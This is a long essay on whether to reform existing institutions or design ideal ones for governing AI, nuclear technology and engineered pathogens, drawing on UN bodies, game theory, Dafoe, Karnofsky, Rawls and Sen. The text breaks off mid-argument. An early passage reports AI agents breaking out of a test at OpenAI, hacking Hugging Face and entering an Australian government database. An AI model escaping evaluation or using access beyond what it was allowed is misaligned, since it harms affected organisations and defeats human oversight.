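# Improving existing institutions or designing ideal ones: two approaches to the global governance of transformative technologies

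## Transformative technologies and the bodies that govern them now

A transformative technology is one that can change the economy, security or society as much as the industrial revolution did, or cause harm on a global scale. The usual examples are artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear technology and engineered pathogens, which are viruses or bacteria altered by people, for instance to spread more easily. A scattered set of treaties, United Nations bodies and regulators deals with these technologies today. People who want better global governance of them disagree about whether to start with these existing arrangements or with a new design.

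The physical properties of each technology affect how far anyone can control it. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these materials are large, expensive and hard to hide. A pathogen can be grown in an ordinary laboratory, on equipment that vaccine makers also buy, and it multiplies on its own once it escapes. Training the most capable AI models takes huge data centres, which only a few firms can afford, but anyone who obtains the finished model's files can copy them.

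Harm from all three can cross borders. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at the American company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A UN expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, held an inquiry into the breach. Its summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that a local failure could spread across borders. Two days after the summary was released, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

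### Why cross-border harm is a problem of collective action

A government that weighs only its own interests will spend too little on preventing accidents that also harm foreigners. Suppose two states, A and B, can each require a safeguard, such as several months of testing before a new AI model goes into use. Each safeguard costs the state that adopts it 3 units and lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both states. That reduction is worth 2 units to each state, whichever one adopts the safeguard. The outcomes are as follows.

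| | B adopts the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the safeguard** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A skips it** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by skipping whether B adopts (2 instead of 1) or skips (0 instead of a loss of 1). B faces the same choice, so both skip and gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had adopted.

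The result depends on *b*, the benefit that one safeguard brings to each state. A state acting alone will adopt a safeguard only if *b* is greater than 3. If both states adopt one, each gains 2*b* − 3, which is positive when *b* is greater than 1.5. When *b* is between 1.5 and 3, both states would be better off if both adopted safeguards, but neither will do so without some assurance about the other.

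Signing an agreement does not supply that assurance, because either state can sign and then skip the safeguard. Breaking the agreement has to leave a state worse off than keeping it. In the table, skipping brings a state 1 unit more than adopting does. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* × *F* exceeds 1, so a penalty of 4 units works only if the chance of detection is better than one in four. States that face the same choice year after year can do without a formal penalty, since each can threaten to drop its own safeguard if the other does. But the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. The two states also need roughly similar estimates of *b*, because a government whose advisers put it at 1 has no reason to join, however good the inspectors are.

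Real cases are often harder than this. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a state with looser rules may gain a competitive edge in AI, leading other states to loosen theirs. Companies that operate in many jurisdictions add to the difficulty. With pathogens, one careless laboratory can undo the precautions of all the others.

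### Global governance and its institutions

Global governance means the rules, bodies and practices by which states, firms and others manage shared problems without a world government. An institution here means any lasting arrangement of rules and roles, from a treaty with no staff to an agency with thousands of employees. An epistemic institution is a body or procedure meant to establish what is true or likely, such as a scientific panel, an inspectorate or a forecasting market. In the example of the two states, epistemic institutions would estimate *b* and find out who had skipped the safeguard, but another body would have to impose the penalty.

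AI has no central institution comparable to the World Trade Organization in world trade. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues described its governance as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping bodies and agreements with no single body in charge. They cited a Council of Europe inventory that attributed 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. Much of this output was soft law (principles, guidelines and recommendations) rather than hard law (treaties and statutes). More bodies have appeared since 2023, with widely varying powers.

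### Bodies that report or convene

The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership and almost no power. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which investigated the July breach, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all governments as well as companies, academics and civil society. The Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. It must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs. The Dialogue lasts up to two days. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

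Neither body can compel anyone to act. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its members will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is not a regulator either. The Panel's formal task is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to see a company's models or records. The Panel also has no budget line of its own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find secretariat support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The staff come from the UN's digital technology office and two specialised agencies. But the United Nations does not review or approve the findings, so the Panel's scientists have more freedom than their dependence on borrowed staff might suggest.

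The Panel has worked quickly so far. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, highlights the Panel's point that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The brief on the OpenAI incident came out on 21 September, about two months after the event.

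The Dialogue has moved more slowly. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, led to an 18-page summary by the co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that having every country present makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must seek "common understandings" among governments before a review in September 2027, as the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. The General Assembly may use that review to decide whether the two bodies continue.

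American opposition could affect that decision. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the US delegate said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. The objection is odd because the Panel cannot receive such authority, but it is a fair guide to how the United States would respond to a stronger body.

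Governments also meet outside the UN. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a high-level AI summit since 2023. The summits have no founding treaty and produce declarations and voluntary promises. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

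The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have made a narrower arrangement. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The channel could in principle give each government early warning of the other's accidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements, as of 17 November, about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

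### Bodies that set standards

A standard sets out good practice for developers or governments, whether or not anyone enforces it. International bodies have issued several AI standards as soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed principles on AI in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the G7 group of large democracies has since written a code of conduct for AI developers.

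More technical work takes place in a network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member, lists ten participants, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Shared testing methods let governments interpret one another's results, which is a step towards agreeing on how large a risk is. However, the guidance does not oblige companies to submit models for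 testing, and the network has no inspectors.

### Bodies that inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known international inspectorate. Founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, it has about 180 member states, about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, monitor it with seals and cameras, and take samples that may reveal undeclared work.

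These rights depend on each state's consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The agency also cannot punish a state that cheats. Its 35-member Board of Governors can report the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council decides what to do.

Biological weapons have no equivalent agency. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the treaty has 189 member states but no independent inspection body. On 7 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of those states in Geneva that the convention also lacks a permanent body to assess new science and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief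 warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported his warning that AI and biotechnology are making the means of developing such weapons easier to obtain. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but it cannot call on international inspectors for routine evidence. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons, by contrast, set up a standing organisation with its own inspectors.

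The working group is trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures must cover the full range of biological threats, including those to agriculture and those that AI makes possible.

### Bodies that order or punish

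The European Commission, the executive of the 27-member European Union, has stronger powers over AI companies than any other international body. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

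The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. A company could avoid it by staying out of the European market, but would give up considerable revenue. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, nor to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Because of the second exemption, it is unclear how far the Act covers an accident like the one in July, when the agents were still under evaluation.

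On paper, the UN Security Council has far more power. The UN Charter lets it issue orders that bind every state and back them with sanctions or military force. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most advanced AI. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain and so falls within the Council's remit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot act against an American or Chinese developer unless that developer's government allows it.

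For now, the governments of the countries where AI companies are based hold most of the power to stop those companies, and each faces the same temptation as the two states in the table.

### Repair or design

States can reinterpret an old international rule to cover a new case, add a provision to it, or write a new framework, as Tallberg and colleagues note. They give the example of the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, which governments amended in 2015 to deal with automated vehicles. A reformer who wants to improve existing institutions in this way might seek a secure budget for the UN's scientific panel, or a standing science body for the Biological Weapons Convention. Another might set the existing bodies aside, ask what the world would build if it were starting from scratch to govern AI or engineered pathogens, and work back from the answer. Time, money and political attention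 are scarce, so effort put into one approach is often unavailable for the other. Should people who want better global governance of transformative technologies repair existing bodies or design new ones?

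## What the marginal and ideal-institution approaches each claim

Reformers who take the marginal approach start from present institutions and look for the next feasible change that would improve them. Those who take the ideal-institution approach first ask which institutions would do the job best if people built them from nothing, then use the answer to guide action. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI relies on borrowed staff and has no right to see companies' records. A marginal reformer would ask which of those faults governments might agree to fix next. Someone taking the second approach would ask what kind of body could best establish the facts about AI, and then whether the panel could grow into it.

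Both reformers choose among changes that are feasible now, but they may rank them differently. Suppose governments would accept one of two reforms to the Panel. A secure budget would improve its work by 3 units and lead to nothing further. A right to request company records would improve its work by only 1 unit, since many companies would refuse, but it would make a full inspectorate more likely later. The marginal reformer chooses the budget. A reformer who has concluded that the world needs an inspectorate, and values one at 40 units, chooses the records reform if it raises the chance of an inspectorate by more than 5 percentage points, because 5 percent of 40 units equals the 2 units given up now. Most reformers look some way ahead, so in practice the two approaches differ by degree.

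### Starting point, size of step and choice of body

The two approaches differ only in where the analysis starts, which is either from existing institutions or from an ideal one. Either approach can recommend a large or a small change, through an existing body or a new one, so there are eight possible combinations of starting point, size of change and type of body. A change counts as large here if it alters who can decide, inspect or punish, and as small if it leaves those powers roughly where they are.

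| Starting point | Step | Body | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | Small | Existing | Amending the road traffic convention to cover automated vehicles |
| Present arrangements | Small | New | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Present arrangements | Large | Existing | A review of the UN Charter under its own rules |
| Present arrangements | Large | New | The World Trade Organization |
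| Blank page | Small | Existing | Early work towards an international AI agency, through current bodies |
| Blank page | Small | New | An experimental journal for AI agents |
| Blank page | Large | Existing | A redrafted UN Charter |
| Blank page | Large | New | A world agency that alone may develop the most advanced AI |

The top and bottom rows are the combinations that people usually have in mind. The other six are mixed cases.

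The UN's scientific panel is a new body, but no government or company lost any power when it began work. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that academics had proposed AI versions of the IAEA, the particle-physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate science panel. It says governments at a 2024 UN summit had "no appetite and even less money" for anything so ambitious, and settled for the scientific panel and a dialogue.

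China's planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) also starts from present arrangements. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the membership rules, structure and priorities of 15 AI governance bodies and agreements. They found no established multilateral body that is open to every state, sets no test of political values and puts development first. In their view, China proposed WAICO in 2025 to fill that gap. They also scored each case out of 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored 1 in June 2026, against 3 for the UN's panel and dialogue, so it was too early to tell how large a step it would be.

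An existing institution's own rules can also provide a way to make large changes. Article 109 of the UN Charter lets member states call a conference to review the whole document. They have never done so, according to Club de Madrid's statement *80 years of an unfulfilled promise*. Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of state and government, has joined a coalition campaigning for such a conference. The coalition does not prescribe a blueprint, as Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* explains, but a conference could propose changes as large as ending the veto. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed negotiations could make a conference possible despite tensions between the great powers.

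The World Trade Organization was a new body when it opened in 1995, but its founders built it from the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, keeping that agreement's trade rules and adding a much stronger system for settling disputes. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), the political scientists Jupille, Mattli and Snidal compare this history to the ship of Theseus, whose keepers replaced it plank by plank.

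People who design ideal institutions may still recommend small steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes four institutions that could govern the most advanced AI: strong national regulation, an international AI agency, an agreement to track AI chips, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train the most powerful models. The paper recommends "incremental, sensible steps" that build on what governments already do, and notes that nuclear regulation took decades to develop.

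In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) offers a case in which the small step is to create a new institution. Scientific journals developed around the abilities and limits of human researchers, and AI agents that do research have different ones. Törnberg therefore derives seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents and illustrates them with MoltJournal, a journal that lets such agents submit work directly through software. He also proposes experiments in which similar groups of agents work under different rules. MoltJournal is a tiny epistemic institution, and researchers could close it without much loss if it failed.

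*A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) sets out a complete new constitution for the UN, which has existed since 1945. Experts convened by the Global Governance Forum, a campaigning organisation, drafted it. They started from a review of the present Charter, so they were not working entirely from scratch.

Perhaps no institution is ever designed on a blank page. Jupille and colleagues assume that international politics has no "blank institutional slate", and that creating one institution always changes a wider set of institutions. Even a world agency with a monopoly on advanced AI would need member states, courts and a bank account. Starting from a blank page is best understood as a way of thinking, in which the designer temporarily sets present arrangements aside to see which are worth keeping.

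### The claim that existing bodies are the realistic option

Supporters of the marginal approach to AI governance argue mainly that it is more feasible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for treaties and institutions, reports that some researchers expect neither to be achievable in the near future. They recommend instead strengthening the regime complex, the scattered bodies and summits that already deal with AI.

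Jupille and colleagues provide some support for this view with a theory of how governments choose institutions. When a new problem arises, a government can use the body that normally handles such problems, select among several candidates, change an existing body's basic rules, or create a new body. A new virus goes to the World Health Organization without much debate, while governments in a North American trade dispute could select either the regional trade body or the World Trade Organization. Revising the EU's founding treaties counts as change, while passing an ordinary EU regulation only uses the treaties. Jupille and colleagues argue that governments consider the four options roughly in the order listed and stop at the first that seems good enough, because they cannot foresee the consequences of every alternative and the later options carry more risk.

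The book's case studies of global commerce from the nineteenth century onwards fit this pattern, and its conclusion stresses the "remarkable staying power" of existing institutions. But a theory about what governments usually do doesn't show whether they choose well. A government that stops at the first acceptable option may never examine a much better one. New institutions can also succeed, even though creating them is slow and rare. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were calling for a court to settle international trade disputes. The Mixed Courts opened only in 1876, after long negotiations, and then operated until 1949, through a British occupation and two world wars. By the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year.

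Feasibility can also change quickly. Chesterman writes that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis", citing the League of Nations and the United Nations, each of which followed a world war. If he is right, new bodies that are infeasible in ordinary times may become feasible at a critical juncture, a short period when large institutional change is much easier than usual.

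### Dafoe's question about ideal governance

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the ideal-institution approach a place in AI research in 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divided the field into three clusters of research, on the technical possibilities of AI, the politics among those who build and control it, and AI ideal governance. The central question of AI ideal governance is "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?"

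Dafoe gives two reasons for asking. People who have worked out what they want to achieve are better able to steer events towards it, and an attractive shared vision can help rivals cooperate by giving them something to agree on.

The previous section's example of two states helps show when a vision could do this. If A and B choose only once, a vision changes nothing, because each still gains by skipping the safeguard. But suppose they choose every year, and each threatens to stop adopting for good once the other skips. A state that keeps adopting then gains 1 unit a year indefinitely, while a state that skips gains 2 units once and nothing afterwards. Let *d* be the value today of a unit that arrives next year. Adopting every year is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 when *d* is at least one half. Mutual adoption can then last without any outside penalty, but so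 can mutual skipping, because neither state gains by being the only one to adopt. A shared vision could help by leading each state to expect the other to adopt.

Dafoe wants designers to settle who decides what, by which voting rules and with what information, and to make sure that powerful governments and companies would have reason to accept the result. He also advises them to learn from political scientists who study constitutions rather than "trying to reinvent good governance". The work would cover the values people share, the institutions that could serve those values, and simple ways to explain the benefits of cooperation to the public.

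He expects this work to help with present decisions too. A future coalition of countries developing AI would have to convince its members that it was well run and outsiders that it was no threat, and AI companies already face similar problems on a smaller scale. Some commitments may also be easier to make early. Many people might agree to share the gains from AI while nobody knows who will grow rich from it, but the eventual winners would have less reason to agree later.

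Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed in his agenda and in the field. If researchers could describe a form of AI governance that was appealing, realistic, robust and self-enforcing, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "one of sequencing", or how to get from the present to that future.

Much then depends on the order in which states join. An arrangement may be stable once every major power has joined and still be out of reach, because the first to join would bear burdens that the others avoid. It is also unclear who "we" are. Chesterman raises this objection to a different work, a 600-page book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in which he counted the word more than 400 times. He argues that states and technology companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common end, so showing why "we" need global governance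 does not explain why they would create it. The objection also applies to Dafoe's question. Dafoe explicitly assumes cooperation, which is fair in a thought experiment, but anyone who wants to act on the answer must first drop that assumption.

### Karnofsky's question about starting from scratch

Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked a broader version of the question four years later in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*. He asks what system of governance someone should set up if they were starting from scratch and could do it however they wanted. He wants a stock of designs that differ radically from anything in wide use, not a comparison of common systems such as presidential and parliamentary government.

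Karnofsky gives three reasons for wanting one. The most practical is about companies whose products could change the world, above all AI companies. Control by shareholders seems wrong for decisions that affect everyone, but a young company is too small and too little known to run itself like a government. Karnofsky had spoken to the heads of more than three organisations with this problem and knew of no expert to send them to. The second is that new states will occasionally appear, perhaps after an existing state collapses or when people settle in space, and their founders may copy familiar constitutions unless someone has worked out better ones.

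The last reason, which he calls "weird", comes from ethics. A person who is 80 percent confident in one moral theory and 20 percent confident in another might imagine a parliament in which the theories hold 80 and 20 seats. Under ordinary majority rule, the larger group would decide everything. Better rules for real parliaments might therefore also help people decide what to do when they are unsure what is right.

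One mechanism on his list is sortition, choosing people at random for a public task. Instead of every American voting for president, 1,000 randomly chosen Americans could be paid to spend several months studying the candidates and then vote. A random group resembles the population, and because it is small, each member has a good reason to take the decision seriously.

Another is proportional decision-making. If a legislature has $1 trillion to spend, a coalition with 51 percent of the votes can normally direct all of it. Under a proportional rule, a coalition with 20 percent of the votes would direct $200 billion. An international fund for AI safety research could work this way, and small states might be more willing to pay into it. The rule is much harder to apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to ban a dangerous type of model. Karnofsky mentions a lottery in which a bill with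 70 percent support has a 70 percent chance of passing. A government that thought the model could cause a catastrophe would probably not accept those odds.

Karnofsky's main argument for thinking early is that founders can choose freely only once, because every later change has to go through the rules they wrote. For example, an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if two-thirds of the member states ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block any change to its own veto.

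This argument is strongest when someone is founding a new institution. WAICO is a current example, since Guey and colleagues found that it was still undecided who would fund it and who would make its decisions. The argument is less useful to reformers of the IAEA or the Biological Weapons Convention, whose basic rules are decades old. Karnofsky also concedes that much of governance depends on who is in charge and on habits and expectations, which a constitution can influence but not dictate. His ideal institution could also keep some traditional structures, since he asks how designers should combine them with unusual mechanisms.

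### Directions of change without an end state

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers how policy should change if machines came to far exceed human intelligence. People with different politics will never agree on the best institutions for such a world, but they might still agree on which way to move from where each of them stands now. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore look for these shared directions instead of describing an ideal. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that has an arrow at every point.

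In this notation, *X* is the weight someone gives to a goal today, *Y* is a set of special circumstances that advanced AI would bring, and *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) is the weight the same person should give to the goal in those circumstances. The method is to look for a simple rule *f* that holds for many values of *X*, without specifying what *X* ought to be.

Guaranteeing everyone in the world an income of $40,000 a year would have cost about $304 trillion in 2017, when the population was 7.6 billion. That is nearly four times that year's world output of about $81 trillion. If AI raised output 75-fold, to about $6,000 trillion, the same guarantee would cost 5 percent of it.

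Suppose an egalitarian today gives this goal a weight of 8 out of 10 and a libertarian gives it 2. The libertarian objects that the taxes would be ruinous and people would stop working. Both objections weaken if the cost falls to 5 percent of output and machines do most of the work. Suppose these changes close a quarter of the gap between each person's present weight, *X*, and 10, so that the new weight is *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + (10 − *X*)/4.

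| | Weight today (*X*) | Weight in the new circumstances (*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*)) |
|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian** | 8 | 8.5 |
| **Libertarian** | 2 | 4 |

Both weights rise, and the libertarian's rises more. The two still disagree and would probably design different institutions, but an adviser could tell both to take income guarantees more seriously without first deciding who is right.

The method fails when *f* has no pattern. Suppose the egalitarian moved from 8 to 5, the libertarian from 2 to 1 and a centrist from 5 to 9, each for unrelated reasons. The rule would then be what Bostrom and colleagues call a "lookup table", a list with a separate entry for every ideology. Analysts would have to defend one set of values or work through each set separately. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude patterns that nobody would want as general policy. If a new weapon gave each of two rivals a stronger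 reason to attack the other, the arrows would point the same way, but following the advice to attack more would leave both worse off.

The paper identifies enough patterns to list desirable features for policy. For instance, everyone alive would bear some risk from the arrival of superintelligent machines, so anyone who cares about fairness has reason to want everyone to share in the benefits. The list also includes continuity, which would protect people from sudden losses of wealth and power, as well as first-principles thinking and the ability to impose global arrangements much faster than states normally negotiate treaties. These features can conflict, since continuity tends to favour existing bodies while speed may require very different ones. The method provides no way to weigh them against each other, and the paper leaves concrete proposals to later research.

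The vector field shares features with both approaches. Like marginal reform, it starts from where people are and specifies no final destination. But its arrows come from thinking about a world very unlike the present one, and they may point to large changes. They are also conditional on *Y*. Superintelligence is assumed to be coming, with no attempt to prove it, so a reader who expects slower progress has less reason to follow the arrows.

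### Hard cases for the definitions

The marginal and ideal-institution approaches are ways of reasoning, so the same proposal can come from either. One example is a UN citizens' assembly of 1,000 members, chosen by lot from the world's population to deliberate on AI. A marginal reformer might propose it because the General Assembly hears mainly from governments and the assembly would be a feasible way to hear from other people. An ideal designer might propose it after asking how humanity could best make collective decisions and concluding that selection by lot should be part of the answer.

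The assembly would be a small step if it only gave advice and a large one if it could block decisions. Whether it counts as a new body is partly a matter of description, since it would be a new organ of an old organisation. The UN Charter's distinction between subsidiary and principal organs is more useful. The General Assembly can set up a subsidiary organ by an ordinary resolution, but adding a principal organ, with the same rank as the Security Council, requires amending the Charter. The campaign group Democracy Without Borders wants a UN Parliamentary Assembly to be a principal organ and hopes that a Charter review will create it.

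The two supporters of the citizens' assembly might later disagree, for example if governments offered a purely advisory version. The marginal reformer would accept it if it was better than having no assembly. The ideal designer would also have to ask whether it would lead to an assembly with real powers or give governments an excuse to stop there, and might reject it.

An "IAEA for AI" is hard to place for a different reason. Its advocates start from an institution in another field, rather than from the bodies that now govern AI or from a blank page. If they asked what AI requires and found that inspection would meet the need, they followed the ideal-institution approach. If they chose the IAEA because it is familiar, they followed neither approach. Chesterman quotes Maas's warning that responses to new technology often rest on such "shallow analogies."

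The beginnings of European integration also don't fit neatly into either approach. In the *Schuman Declaration* (1950), the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. This new body would have real power over the two industries, and Schuman presented it as a first step towards a united Europe. Yet he said that Europe would not be made "according to a single plan", and he had no design for the united Europe he wanted. His proposal therefore does not meet a strict definition of the ideal-institution approach, which requires some account of the institutions that would do the job best. It was not purely marginal either, because Schuman chose coal and steel partly because they might lead to wider integration.

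## Whether improvement needs an ideal to aim at

Schuman had no design for the united Europe he wanted. Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers can safely do without such a design. Their debate has mostly been about justice within a single society, but many of their arguments apply to any institutions that people can compare and change, including treaties and international agencies.

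### Rawls's division

The American philosopher John Rawls began the modern debate in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by dividing the theory of justice into ideal and non-ideal parts. Ideal theory describes the principles of a perfectly just society. Non-ideal theory asks how to deal with injustice, for example when citizens may disobey an unjust law. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first, because people could not deal with actual injustices systematically without it. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), on relations between societies, he described non-ideal theory as the search for a way to reach the long-term goal, usually in gradual steps. Each step should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

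Rawls made two generous assumptions about the ideal society: that it is not too poor or troubled to sustain just institutions, and that almost everyone in it accepts and follows the principles of justice. Philosophers call the second assumption full compliance.

Rawls's ideal theory assumes full compliance, which makes it an odd guide to treaties. If every state kept its promises, a ban on biological weapons would need no inspectors or penalties. People who design ideal institutions often assume less than full compliance. Dafoe, for instance, wanted self-enforcing arrangements, which matter only if some members might cheat. A reformer can therefore reject Rawls's version of ideal theory and still try to design ideal institutions.

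Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, distinguishes three possible uses for an ideal of perfect justice: as a benchmark for judging which of two societies is more just, as a target for long-term reform, or as a guide to how people may respond to injustice, such as whether they may use violence. Someone can think an ideal useless as a benchmark and still want one as a target. Much of the argument between Rawls's critics and defenders depends on the difference between these two uses.

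### Comparing two options without knowing the best

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes the best-known argument against the benchmark. He argues that people choosing between two policies need a way to compare them, and that a description of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* summarises his analogy with mountains. Anyone can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring both, and Everest's greater height is irrelevant.

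Sen gives two reasons against ranking options by how close they come to the ideal, as a defender of ideals might propose. First, options differ in several respects at once, and the ideal does not determine how much each respect matters. Second, an option closer to the ideal can be worse than one further from it. A person who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

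Barrett adds that a good measure of closeness would make the ideal unnecessary. Suppose the perfect society has no oppression, and societies with less oppression are closer to it. Anyone who can measure oppression can then compare two societies directly, without referring to the ideal. An ideal would be essential only if justice required some middle amount of a thing, so that both more and less were worse, and he has never come across a plausible principle of that kind.

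Sen also doubts that fair-minded people would agree on an ideal. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious claim that doesn't depend on self-interest, and people with different theories of justice would give the flute to different children. Yet people who disagree about perfect justice can still agree on particular improvements. Campaigners against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did not need to agree on what a perfect society would be, and did not expect abolition to produce one.

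The flute is an awkward example for Sen, because the choice is between three options that are all available. The disagreement that keeps people from settling on an ideal can also keep them from settling a comparison. Sen accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled, but he claims that enough of them can be settled to guide action, as with slavery.

Sen also objects to judging institutions by their rules alone. He contrasts two Sanskrit words for justice: *niti*, which refers to correct rules and organisation, and *nyaya*, which refers to what actually happens to people. However proper the rules, there is no *nyaya* if the powerful can still prey on the weak, as big fish eat small fish. By this standard, a well-designed treaty achieves very little if its members ignore it.

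### When a better step leads away from the goal

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, A. John Simmons (2010) defends Rawls by arguing that reformers want to reach a goal as well as compare options. A climber who wants to reach the highest summit cannot just keep walking uphill, because the nearest slope may lead to a lower summit with a valley beyond it. Similarly, a reform can make a society more just this year but delay or block greater justice later. Simmons cares less about which of two options is better than about whether each lies on a route to the goal.

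The Crooked Timber blog post *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) mentions an even harder case, in which a society can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. Someone who simply ranked this year's options would not see that choice.

A small example shows how Sen and Simmons can both be right. Suppose some states have an agreement to control a dangerous technology and could add any of three features: inspection, sanctions against cheats, and voluntary reporting of accidents. The table gives the yearly value of each possible agreement to its members.

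| Features in the agreement | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Inspection | 3 |
| Sanctions | 3 |
| Voluntary reporting | 5 |
| Inspection and reporting | 4 |
| Sanctions and reporting | 4 |
| Inspection and sanctions | 9 |
| All three | 7 |

Inspection and sanctions are worth little separately because deterrence needs both a chance of detection and a penalty, as in the earlier example of two states. Without sanctions, inspectors cost money and expose cheats whom nobody punishes, while sanctions imposed without inspections punish states on suspicion alone. Voluntary reporting helps a little in a weak agreement but does harm in a strong one, perhaps because states that fear punishment send in misleading reports, which waste inspectors' time.

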